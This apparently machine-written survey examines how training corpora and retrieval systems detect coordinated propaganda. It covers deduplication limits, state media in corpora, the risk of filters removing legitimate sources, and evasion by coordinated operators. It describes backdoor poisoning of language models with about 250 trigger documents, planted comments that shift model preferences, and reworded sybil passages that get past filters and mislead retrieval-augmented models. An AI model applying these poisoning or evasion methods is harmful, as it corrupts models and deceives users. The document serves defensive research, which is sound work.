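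Developers already filter their corpora for other reasons, and some of the usual steps, such as blocklists of web addresses, also affect coordinated material. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, used blocklists of propaganda domains to prepare data for a model covering 34 European languages. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which held about 5% of the documents. This catches propaganda on unlisted sites, but it can't distinguish it from independent Russian-language reporting on the war.

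The other step is near-duplicate removal, usually with a method called MinHash. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. The program breaks each document into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of text. This version uses five characters, while others use five words.
2. A hash function turns every shingle into a number, and the program keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the Jaccard similarity of their shingles. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.
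3. The program divides each signature into 14 bands of eight numbers. It compares two documents only if at least one of their bands is identical.
4. If the signatures indicate a similarity of at least 0.8, the program links the documents. It treats each connected component as a cluster and keeps one document from it.

For two documents with similarity *s*, the chance of a comparison is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

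| Similarity | Chance that the program compares the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | More than 99.9% |

Suppose a network copies a 100-word text, which contains 96 five-word shingles. If it changes one word in the middle, 91 of the original shingles remain and the similarity is 91/101, or 0.90. MinHash will almost certainly detect the copy. If it replaces every tenth word, only 50 remain. The similarity falls to 50/142, or 0.35, and MinHash will almost certainly miss the copy, although a reader would see that the texts were nearly the same. A full paraphrase would share even fewer shingles.

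MinHash also misses exact copies inside longer documents. If two pages contain the same 600-word article, each with 300 words of different menus and comments, their similarity is only about 0.5. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of old Polish texts, reports that about 6% of a sample of documents still had at least half their content in the training set after near-duplicates were removed.

Copies that escape filtering can still influence a model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether a model had memorized a sequence after training on ten slightly different versions of it. Replacing four tokens (word fragments) in the copies lowered the detection score only from 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance.

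Some developers also compare documents by meaning. *DecomposeRL* (2026) does this because MinHash misses paraphrased claims. In *ManufactuBERT* (2025), MinHash and a meaning-based method together removed about 80% of a collection of manufacturing documents. Such filtering may suit a specialized model, but on news it could treat two newspapers' own reports of an event as redundant, much as GuardRAG did with paraphrases.

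Which copy a pipeline keeps also matters. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers source priority and document quality, so it can keep a news agency's original and delete a propaganda site's altered copy. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates, then repeats some of these documents up to ten times, because moderately duplicated documents tended to be higher quality than those that appeared once or extremely often. A network that placed an article on the right number of sites could therefore increase the article's weight in training.

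MinHash deduplication resembles an account detector, with documents as the nodes and shingles as the traces. But it works on individual documents, without using information about who published them. If two sites share a thousand articles, it finds a thousand pairs of duplicates but doesn't link the sites, and then it deletes the copies that would have revealed the link.

### State media in the corpus and the model

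DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These pages are a tiny share of the archive, and their presence doesn't show that any model learned from them. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, by giving it the openings of known articles. The model reproduced almost all of an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But it reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab took this as evidence that Meta's filtering had kept those pages out. The model may instead have trained on them without memorizing them, since models memorize only a small part of their training data.

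In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a corpus directly, using 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that openly distributes officially approved content. Of the two sets, the scripted articles resemble coordinated inauthentic behavior, because many newspapers print government-written text under their own names.

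They compared both collections with 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. Two documents matched if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. For documents of equal length, this threshold corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.11, which is low enough to catch pages that reuse a few passages. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The share rose to 24% among documents mentioning plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. CulturaX's creators had already cleaned and deduplicated the corpus.

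A blocklist of known government and news domains would have missed 88% of the matched documents and deleted a lot of unrelated material. Government and court domains supplied 1.65% of the documents with usable addresses, and roughly nine in ten of those documents can't have matched. Text matching does better here, but it needs a collection of known propaganda to start from. It also doesn't show whether a site reprinted a passage to promote it, report on it or criticize it.

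To test how scripted news affects a model, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary CulturaX text. They then trained each version to answer questions and compared its answers with those of the original model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favorably to China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model agreed, while the model with the most training on scripted news called China a democracy.

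The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in an ordinary training run. The articles came last in training, and later material tends to have more influence. There was also little other Chinese text to balance them.

Waight and colleagues then audited commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with the answers translated into one language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the control questions. The pattern also held for GPT-4o and two Claude models, with a language model as the judge, and for questions from real users. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken by few people elsewhere, answers in the local language were more favorable to the government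 where the press was less free.

These commercial models are now old, though Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the results on newer ones. A larger problem is that ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favorable to China than English writing is, and the audits can't separate its influence from that of state media. The corpus search and the training experiment make state media a plausible cause, but no one has trained a commercial model without the matched documents to see how its answers would change. Removing those documents also wouldn't restore criticism that censors had kept off the web.

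### Why 250 documents may leave no cluster

A much smaller set of documents can plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

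A coordination detector would find little to link the poisoned documents. Each one combined an excerpt of ordinary text, the trigger and random gibberish, so two of them might share only the trigger. An attacker could also spread them over many sites. Even a very accurate filter would mostly raise false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about four million of the 40 billion documents in the K2-V2 corpus. If it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, fewer than one in 10,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

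Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data. A quality filter would probably remove most gibberish pages collected from the web, but not necessarily all. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined nonsense pages that a tool called Nepenthes generates to trap crawlers. The cleaning process for FineWeb, a widely used training dataset, kept 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had archived. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

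DFRLab cites the figure of 250 in its warning about propaganda, but a backdoor is different from a changed belief. An invented trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so no other training text offsets their effect, whereas a claim about Ukraine competes with all the other text about Ukraine in the corpus.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding short comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to a model's training data would give the model the same preference. When these comments made up 0.001% of the data, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favored company in 63.7% of tests, up from 52.5%. At 0.1%, the share rose to 71.5%. After further training on ordinary conversations, the preference was only two to three percentage points above that of a model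 trained without the comments.

Even the lowest dose required far more copies than Souly and colleagues' backdoor. It amounted to about 520,000 word fragments, or roughly 10,000 short comments, all drawn from 40 texts. That much repetition should be easy to detect, but only if the filter compares comments instead of whole pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would survive a real cleaning process:

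- 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13% of all pages an attacker might try. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

Rewriting web text with a language model before training, another common step, removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Coordination detection may therefore be more useful against attempts to change a model's beliefs, which need many documents, than against backdoors. Claims in a data void, where little else has been written on the topic, may need fewer documents.

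### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested coordination signals on a training corpus, either by measuring how accurately they find hidden networks or by training models with and without the flagged sources. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages with open comment forms and checking for new comments between crawls, but they tested neither. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used repeated text and leaked prompts as evidence that a language model had written a campaign's articles, but investigators already knew about the campaign.

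A developer that already removes near-duplicates could build such a test by first recording which domains appear in each cluster and counting how often each pair appears together. Newman's co-authorship formula, which gives less weight to texts that many sites carry, would keep widely syndicated stories from dominating the count. Waight and colleagues' matched documents could provide some of the labels. The developer could then train small models on each version of the corpus to see whether removing or merging the flagged sources changed their answers. The method would still miss paraphrases, and it could not use the quarter of CulturaX's Chinese documents that have no reliable web address.

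## Legitimate sources removed by mistake

A filter can be right about nearly every source it checks and still remove more legitimate sources than deceptive ones. Suppose it checks 100,000 sources, of which 500 belong to deceptive networks. With 90% recall, it flags 450 of the 500. With a 2% false-positive rate, it also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 legitimate sources, so only 18% of the sources it flags are deceptive. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 100 legitimate sources, and about 82% of the sources it flags are deceptive.

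Precision depends just as much on how common deceptive sources are:

| Deceptive sources among 100,000 | Precision at a 2% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 98% |
| 500 | 18% | 82% |
| 50 | 2% | 31% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the open web. Researchers usually test detectors on pools like those in the top rows, because a random sample would contain too few deceptive sources to study. Precision measured on such a pool doesn't carry over to a collection where deceptive sources are rare, even if the detector's error rates are the same.

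A detector may also work less well on campaigns and communities that were not in its training data. Vargas and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ten state-backed Twitter campaigns from four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen users. Its precision was 98.5% on new activity by the campaigns and communities it had trained on, but 60.2% on unfamiliar ones. Precision fell further, to 28.3%, when campaigns were rarer in the test, although that version had also trained on fewer campaigns. The 60.2% result implies that the classifier flagged at least about a fifth of the legitimate activity. At that rate, if only 0.5% of the activity were deceptive, precision would be about 2%.

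Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook legitimate activity for a campaign. Three of those days had an event that politicians were reacting to: the 2019 State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency that month, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The other seven days had little activity and no obvious explanation. Vargas and colleagues concluded that the method raised too many false alarms to use at scale, though it might give human analysts useful evidence.

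### Ordinary behavior that looks coordinated

In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) describe a searchable archive of more than 1.35 billion news articles from Common Crawl. They call identical text in several outlets at the same time "a marker of coordinated inauthentic behaviour", and say that searching for repeated text also "reveals legitimate syndication patterns". They kept duplicates in the archive partly so that researchers could study syndication. Researchers who find repeated text still have to work out whether it is inauthentic coordination or legitimate syndication.

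Legitimate copying is common enough that a filter relying on text alone would flag mostly legitimate articles. Metales and colleagues measured a near-copy rate of 18.9%. At that rate, a rule that flagged every near-copy would flag 18,900 of 100,000 articles. If 500 of the 100,000 came from deceptive networks, the rule's precision would be below 3% even if it caught all 500. Requiring more copies would help only partly. Of the 12,243 groups of near-copies they found, 4,693 covered at least three outlets and 835 at least six. Their categories did not include deceptive networks, so a few of these copies may have come from such networks.

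In a sample of recent US newspaper articles, the Associated Press appeared in 1,664 groups of duplicates, more than any other provider, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). These copies often differ slightly. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) explains that the agency's staff, its local bureaus and the newspapers could each edit a story, and that newspapers also cut stories to fit the page. Small changes are therefore poor evidence that someone is trying to disguise a copy.

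Local papers with the same owner may share a page template, a server and an analytics account as well as articles. Evidence of shared ownership is usually stronger than textual evidence, but it would flag these papers too. The important question, as with Metric Media's 338 sites, is whether readers can tell who owns them.

A legitimate newspaper can end up in a deceptive cluster because sites in the cluster copied its articles. *NELA-PS* (2024) examined "pink slime" sites, which imitate local newspapers and produce much of their content automatically. In three periods, these sites copied 36,063 articles from authentic local outlets and 12,447 from the Associated Press. A detector that looks for connected components could group the newspapers with the sites that copied them.

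Press releases can lead outlets to publish at the same time as well as in similar words. A scientific journal may give reporters a study in advance on condition that nobody publishes before a set hour. Dozens of outlets then publish within minutes of each other, often with the same quotations. Emergency notices may appear even closer together, because local governments, broadcasters and aid agencies all repeat the official wording as fast as they can. A detector would register much the same pattern in both cases, but removing an evacuation order could do far more harm than removing a copied press release.

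Activists often coordinate openly, for example by giving supporters a statement to publish on their own sites. Viral trends and shared identities can also lead people to act alike without a plan, as Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. A detector flagged accounts in their data on the 2019 UK general election, but they describe these accounts only as coordinated because they had no way to tell whether the accounts were authentic.

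Translations are harder to find by matching words, but a detector that compares meaning across languages could link a broadcaster's English article to its own Spanish version. News agencies also adapt each other's reports. *Rewrite the News* (2026) found that one agency often paraphrased, summarized or split the sentences it reused from foreign agencies. The Pravda network also relies heavily on machine translation, so a detector that finds translations would flag both honest and deceptive publishers.

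### Mistakes at Facebook and Twitter

On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior. One of the Pages, called Resisters, had created an event for a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally. Five legitimate Pages were co-hosting it. Facebook's *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018) says the company disabled the event, although about 2,600 users had expressed interest and more than 600 had said they would attend.

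The protest was real. Activists had been planning it since June, at first mostly offline, according to KPBS (2018). One organizer feared that the removal would reduce turnout and make people wrongly believe a Russian bot was behind the event, Manila Bulletin (2018) reported. The digital rights group EFF (2018) wrote that Facebook had "stumbled", but EFF later corrected its article because Facebook had not attributed the accounts to any country. A known Internet Research Agency account had administered the Resisters Page for seven minutes, but Facebook considered this too little evidence to name the agency.

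Facebook did not call the removal a mistake in its statement, and it may well have been right about the Resisters Page. The harm came from also removing an event that five legitimate groups were using. A source filter could make a similar mistake by blocking a coalition's website because one member was a front.

In February 2019, Twitter removed 228 accounts from its public dataset of more than 3,000 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, after concluding that a different network in Venezuela had run them. According to Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019), one similarity between the two groups was that both had used the same relatively obscure internet phone provider to create accounts. An investigator could similarly make the mistake of linking two websites because they share a small hosting company.

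By then, the Senate Intelligence Committee had used the data in a hearing exhibit that showed an apparent surge in Russian activity in 2017, and Bloomberg News had published an analysis of the surge. The accounts were central to the surge, which disappeared once Twitter corrected the data.

The 228 accounts still belonged to a trolling network, so a filter could reasonably have excluded them. But labeling them as Russian would have been false. Patrick Warren, a Clemson University economist who studied the accounts, said it was relatively easy to identify coordinated activity but hard to attribute it, even with Twitter's private data. Merging copies is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake because it doesn't require anyone to name the operator.

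### Who bears the cost

A filter tuned on one language may work badly in another. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) used the same method to remove duplicates from Armenian news and from a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. The method removed 22.4% of the Armenian documents but 0.9% of the Russian ones. They don't report how many of the Armenian copies came from different outlets, but a cutoff that seemed cautious in Russian could flag much of the Armenian press.

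Small languages also have fewer sources to replace those a filter removes. The final Armenian collection came from 19 outlets, and the largest supplied 17% of the documents. In the archive that Lazzaroni and colleagues built, one language classifier classified about 507 million articles as English and 9,065 as Irish. Removing the few legitimate outlets that cover a local story could create a data void for a deceptive network to fill.

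Topics with one source carry a similar risk in any language, as CoordGuard's losses on single-source questions showed. Metales and colleagues tested the rule requiring two separate groups of reports. When 80% of true claims had a single origin, the rule accepted only 22% of all true claims.

The organizers in Washington could see that their event had disappeared. But if a filter excludes a publisher's site from an AI assistant's index, the publisher may never find out, because the site still works and readers still arrive from elsewhere. A drop in readers from AI assistants could have many other causes. Readers may not notice either, because an answer doesn't normally list the sources that a filter removed.

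Small publishers may also have trouble proving they are legitimate. Lazzaroni and colleagues could not identify the country of 43,167 of the 103,052 domains in their archive. Most of these lacked a Wikidata entry, a place on a list of known outlets, or usable contact details. A reviewer would need the same kind of information to clear a site.

### Exclusion lists and viewpoint bias

Supporters of behavior-based exclusion lists argue that such lists can treat all political views alike. According to Facebook's *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* (2018), the company relied on behavior when it removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts in October 2018. Such a rule can also apply to mainstream politics. In June 2019, Twitter disclosed that it had suspended 130 fake accounts associated with Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya, a Catalan pro-independence party.

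Critics of this approach reply that people who agree with each other often behave alike. Twitter made this argument against outside researchers who searched for accounts resembling those it had removed, saying such searches often caught "legitimate voices who share a particular political viewpoint". Twitter had an interest in discouraging research that made its platform look manipulated, but its warning fits Luceri and colleagues' finding that TikTok users who replied to similar people were mostly sincere partisans.

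The same problem affects websites. *NewsCompare* (Pop and Popa, 2019) describes a tool, tested in Romania, that compares the text of news sites and maps the links between them. Pop and Popa infer that sites with strong links and similar content are "likely to share the same allegiance", and suggest checking text matches by hand. That inference may be useful to a researcher, but a filter that treated it as evidence of deception would penalize political allies for quoting and linking to each other.

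A neutral rule can also have very unequal effects. The deduplication method that Arakelyan and colleagues used took no account of politics or nationality, yet it removed about 25 times as large a share of the Armenian collection as of the Russian one. It could also affect one political camp more than another if that camp relied more on small sites that share articles. The results also depend on where investigators look, because a search that starts from known networks will mostly find similar ones.

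One political side may run more deceptive networks than another, so unequal removal rates don't prove bias. A fairer test would take sources that investigators have confirmed as legitimate and compare how often a list wrongly excludes those of each political orientation. Outsiders could run this test only if they knew which sources the list excluded, and Google's bulletins, for example, don't name the domains it blocks.

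### Comparing the remedies

Human review can prevent many wrongful removals if reviewers have evidence beyond the coordination score. At a 2% false-positive rate, the filter in the opening example would flag 2,440 sources for them to check. If they cleared 90% of the legitimate sources and confirmed 95% of the deceptive ones, the filter would remove 199 legitimate sources instead of 1,990, and precision would rise from 18% to 68%.

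Some judgments are easier for reviewers than others. Two of the researchers in the study by Metales and colleagues separately labelled 100 pairs of articles. They always agreed on whether the articles were copies or had a common source, but disagreed on the exact category for 16 pairs, most often between wire copy and articles shared by papers with the same owner. Finding out whether an owner is hiding takes longer. Twitter said that its investigations of removed accounts could take from several days to many months.

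Notice and appeal can catch mistakes that reviewers miss, but the notice has to be credible and clear. HuffPost reported that several of the Washington activists thought Facebook's email looked like spam or phishing. At least one organizer received a longer message that explained the decision and offered help promoting a new event page. The new page soon had more than 1,500 people attending or interested. An AI company could let publishers who prove that they control a domain see whether a filter has flagged it and why. Deceptive operators could use this service too, so the company might have to withhold some details. Publishers can't appeal decisions they don't know about, so the company would also need to audit random samples of its removals.

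Discounting sources usually does less harm than removing them, but a mistaken discount still does some. In the earlier example, five independent sources gave a claim a probability of 46%. If a filter wrongly merges the five into one, the probability falls to 14%, only slightly above the 10% left if it deleted them all. The main advantage of merging over deletion is that the model and the reader can still check the claim. A partial discount preserves more of the evidence. Using Dong and colleagues' formula with an 80% copying rate and an 18% chance that each pair is connected, the five sources count as about 3.75, which gives a probability of 34%.

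Metales and colleagues repeated their merging test on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims. The share of true claims accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points for Phi-4, but by 10 points for Llama 3.2.

Labeling reports as copies can make a model trust them too little. When three outlets reported claims about invented people in different words, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the false claims. When a note called the reports rewrites of one story, it accepted only 36% of them. If a detector attached that note to independent reports by mistake, the model could reject good evidence. After a single report without a note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims. After three identical reports with a note saying they had one source, it accepted no claims, true or false. The model treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

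The best threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that a source is deceptive, removal does less expected harm than keeping it when

*p* > *C*ᵣ / (*C*ᵣ + *C*ₖ)

where *C*ᵣ is the cost of removing a legitimate source and *C*ₖ is the cost of keeping a deceptive one. If wrongful removal is nine times as costly, *p* must exceed 90%. Even with a 0.1% false-positive rate, the filter in the opening example would fall short, because an average flagged source has only an 82% chance of being deceptive. But if wrongly merging a legitimate source costs half as much as leaving a deceptive one alone, the threshold for merging is 33%, which that filter easily meets. An operator could therefore merge automatically and send possible removals to reviewers.

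An operator can also choose how many false alarms to tolerate. Li and colleagues set CoordGuard's calibrated gate this way, using 500 clean questions for comparison. With the tolerated rate set at 10%, it filtered 9.6% of clean questions and 51% of attacked ones. This controls the false-positive rate but not precision. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, only about one in 190 filtered questions would be an attacked one.

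Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires many legitimate examples. With *n* examples, this method can't guarantee a rate below 1/(*n* + 1), so 500 examples allow a minimum of about 0.2%, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. An operator setting a separate threshold for Armenian outlets, using only the 19 in Arakelyan and colleagues' collection, could not guarantee a rate below 5%.

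## How operators avoid detection

A threshold high enough to avoid flagging most legitimate publishers also leaves operators room to work below it, and some deliberately adapt to avoid detection. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted the intervals between their posts and imitated the language of genuine communities. The Chinese promotion network likewise changed its titles after a television program exposed the use of ranked lists. Language models make many of these changes easy, because a program can write a new version of the same message for every account or website.

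### Rewording the text

In a sybil attack, one person poses as many independent ones. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested a version in which the supposedly independent sources also use different words. For each question, a language model wrote six passages of about 100 words supporting the same wrong answer, and a second model checked that the passages supported it. For comparison, Lee and Kim also made groups of six nearly identical passages.

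They tried to catch both kinds of group with two filters. One compared words and flagged passages with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.60. The other compared meaning, using the cosine similarity of the passages' vectors with three different cutoffs.

| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Legitimate same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
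| Meaning, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Meaning, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Meaning, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Rewording defeated the word filter completely but not the meaning filter. The middle cutoff looks like a reasonable compromise, but it may do worse in use than in the table, which counts catches by group and false alarms by pair. Six genuine passages on one topic form 15 pairs. At a false alarm rate of 1.8% per pair, the filter would flag at least one pair in up to 27% of such groups. At 12.1%, it would flag an average of almost two pairs per group.

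Rewording the planted passages also made a model more likely to give the answer the attacker wanted. Lee and Kim gave a model ten passages for each of 500 questions: six planted ones, two that supported the right answer and two fillers. The model gave the planted answer to 4.0% of questions when the planted passages were nearly identical and to 22.8% when they were reworded. It was right slightly less often (16.4% versus 19.2%) with the near-identical passages, which mostly made it decline to answer or give some other wrong answer.

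The size of this difference is uncertain. The test used one model and a fixed mix of passages, and 4.0% is surprisingly low. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a single planted passage succeeded nearly half the time, though with a different model and different scoring. The near-identical groups may have done badly partly because repeating a weak passage six times doesn't make it stronger, while writing six different versions gives the attacker more chances to produce a convincing one.

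### Spreading out the posts

To test timing as well as text, a researcher needs a campaign whose members are known. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then added invented campaigns of five to 20 channels each to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote about ten ordinary posts a day for each channel in the style of a real one, along with a few posts that pushed a fictional story.

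Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how often a detector scored a campaign channel higher than a real one. On this measure, a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

| Signal | Campaign that leaves the signal in place | Campaign that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than chance |
| Synchronized posts | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

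The channels avoided the first three signals by rewording their posts, leaving out links and spreading the posts over several hours. A detector that compared words still scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on many of the reworded campaigns, mainly because the posts kept mentioning the same invented organizations. Its score fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the story was a vague rumor without distinctive names.

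Comparing meaning worked on every campaign whose channels each posted about the story four times a day, even when half wrote in Russian and half in English. It was much less useful when the channels posted about a vague rumor once a day. The scores were still high, at 0.87 and 0.94, but real channels far outnumbered campaign channels. Among the ten highest-scoring channels, on average only one belonged to the easier of the two quiet campaigns, and fewer than one to the harder.

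For the harder campaign, a threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. If all 195 real channels were active, that is about 32 mistakes and a precision of 20%. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. But the detector that compared words flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025. Switching detectors to correct one political bias could therefore introduce another.

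The invented channels were only two weeks old, and all their text came from one model. A patient operator could use older channels and more varied writing. But observing channels for longer might reveal a quiet campaign that two weeks of posts did not.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which language models wrote the ordinary channels' posts. Every detector failed there, and the one that compared meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61. They failed mainly because the simulated ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first test, which made their campaign posts harder to notice. This failure is weak evidence about real Telegram channels today, but detection could get harder if many legitimate publishers start writing with the same few models.

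Some simulated channels also repeated a campaign's story in their own words after seeing it. In each of two runs, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, and 11 of them had repeated the story this way. Comparing meaning can't distinguish members of a campaign from people the campaign has persuaded.

### When automation leaves its own traces

Automated accounts may behave in similar ways. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 50 accounts, all run by the same language model. Ten tried to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users with a range of political views. In the first version of the experiment, the ten knew only their goal. In the second they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they periodically discussed and chose a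 strategy.

The campaign accounts behaved more alike as they learned more about each other. The average similarity of their posts rose from 0.89 to 0.90 and then 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary accounts. A measure of how often they reposted the same material rose from 0.28 to 0.31 and then 0.35, compared with 0.11 for ordinary accounts. Knowing who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as planning together.

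Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector, and their setup probably makes detection look easier than it would be. Ten accounts promoting one candidate will write more similar posts than 40 people who disagree about politics. A fairer comparison would use sincere supporters of the same candidate. The accounts also had no instructions to avoid detection. The researchers describe the coordination as emerging without explicit guidelines, but according to their appendix, the second version's prompt added instructions for coordination. Some of the increase may have been a response to those instructions.

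Alethea's *PromptPasta* (August 2025) described at least 400 accounts on X that mostly supported the Trump administration and appeared to use a language model to write replies to other people's posts. The replies varied in wording but repeated the same adjectives, such as "honest" and "transparent" for the White House press secretary.

Alethea, which sells detection software, reports that its system found parts of the network from account details and posting behavior, but that the varied wording made the rest harder to find. Most of the accounts were created in batches on the same dates. Some used the same profile photos, and nearly all the activity took place during the day on weekdays. One account posted what looked like a chatbot's error message, which Alethea reproduced word for word with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

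These clues have equivalents on the web, where an analyst could compare domain registration dates and the photos of supposed authors instead of account creation dates and profile photos. However, the network averaged only about one post per account per day, the same rate as TeleTwin's quiet campaigns, so an analyst relying on meaning alone might have missed it. Alethea also doesn't report how many legitimate accounts share the suspicious traits. Investigators can describe only the campaigns they find, and an operator who registers accounts one at a time and checks each post for error messages is less likely to be found.

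### Moving to a trusted host

An operator can also change where the material appears without changing its text or timing. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions remains easy to find in the EU, partly because the Pravda network republishes it. A blocklist can include the Pravda sites but can't reasonably include every respected publication that cites them.

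In *Link by link* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) identified 919 sites outside the Pravda network that had linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts then read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English.

| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, but without mentioning the influence operation | 11% |
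| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
| Only in a peripheral area, such as the comments | 5% |

More than three-quarters of the sites mainly published opinion or commentary, but the pages that treated Pravda as credible also included articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Wikipedia editors have cited the network too. Most of the Wikipedia links that DFRLab collected led to a single domain from the earliest version of the network.

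The 81% is a share of sites, not of all links to Pravda, and it doesn't measure whether the cited claims were false. A writer may have used a Pravda page for an accurate quotation. Hundreds of linking sites is also a small number compared with the more than six million articles that ISD says the network has published. Still, once a writer repeats a claim from Pravda, a filter that blocks Pravda no longer blocks the claim. The operator may have only published on a subject that the writer was searching for, and done nothing else to get the claim repeated.

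ISD warns that links can also help Pravda pages rank higher in search results, because search engines treat links as signals of trust even when the linking page disputes the article. ISD did not measure this effect.

Penalizing every site that links to the network would make matters worse. Only about 5% of the sites ISD reviewed were connected to the Russian state or its influence operations, so the rule would identify such sites with a precision of about 5%. It would also penalize NewsGuard, the only site with more than a million monthly visits that properly described the network.

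The links are more useful as evidence of where a claim came from. If three magazines link to the same Pravda article, a system can count their reports as partly dependent without labeling any of them deceptive. This works only when writers disclose their source, because a detector has little evidence to use when a magazine paraphrases the article without linking to it.

### What evasion costs

Defenders sometimes argue that these methods make the operator's task harder. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced a filter called RAGDefender, predicts that synonyms will help only a little because planted passages must keep certain key terms to stay similar in meaning. More broadly, defenders argue that planted sources must agree with each other, match the user's question well enough to be retrieved, and be numerous enough to outweigh genuine sources. Each requirement should leave a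 pattern that a detector can find.

The first requirement has the strongest evidence. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that varying the planted passages more raised attack success against two clustering filters from about 2% to between 26% and 38%, still far below the roughly 90% without a filter. CoordGuard also held up fairly well against attackers who adapted to it, but CleanBase did not.

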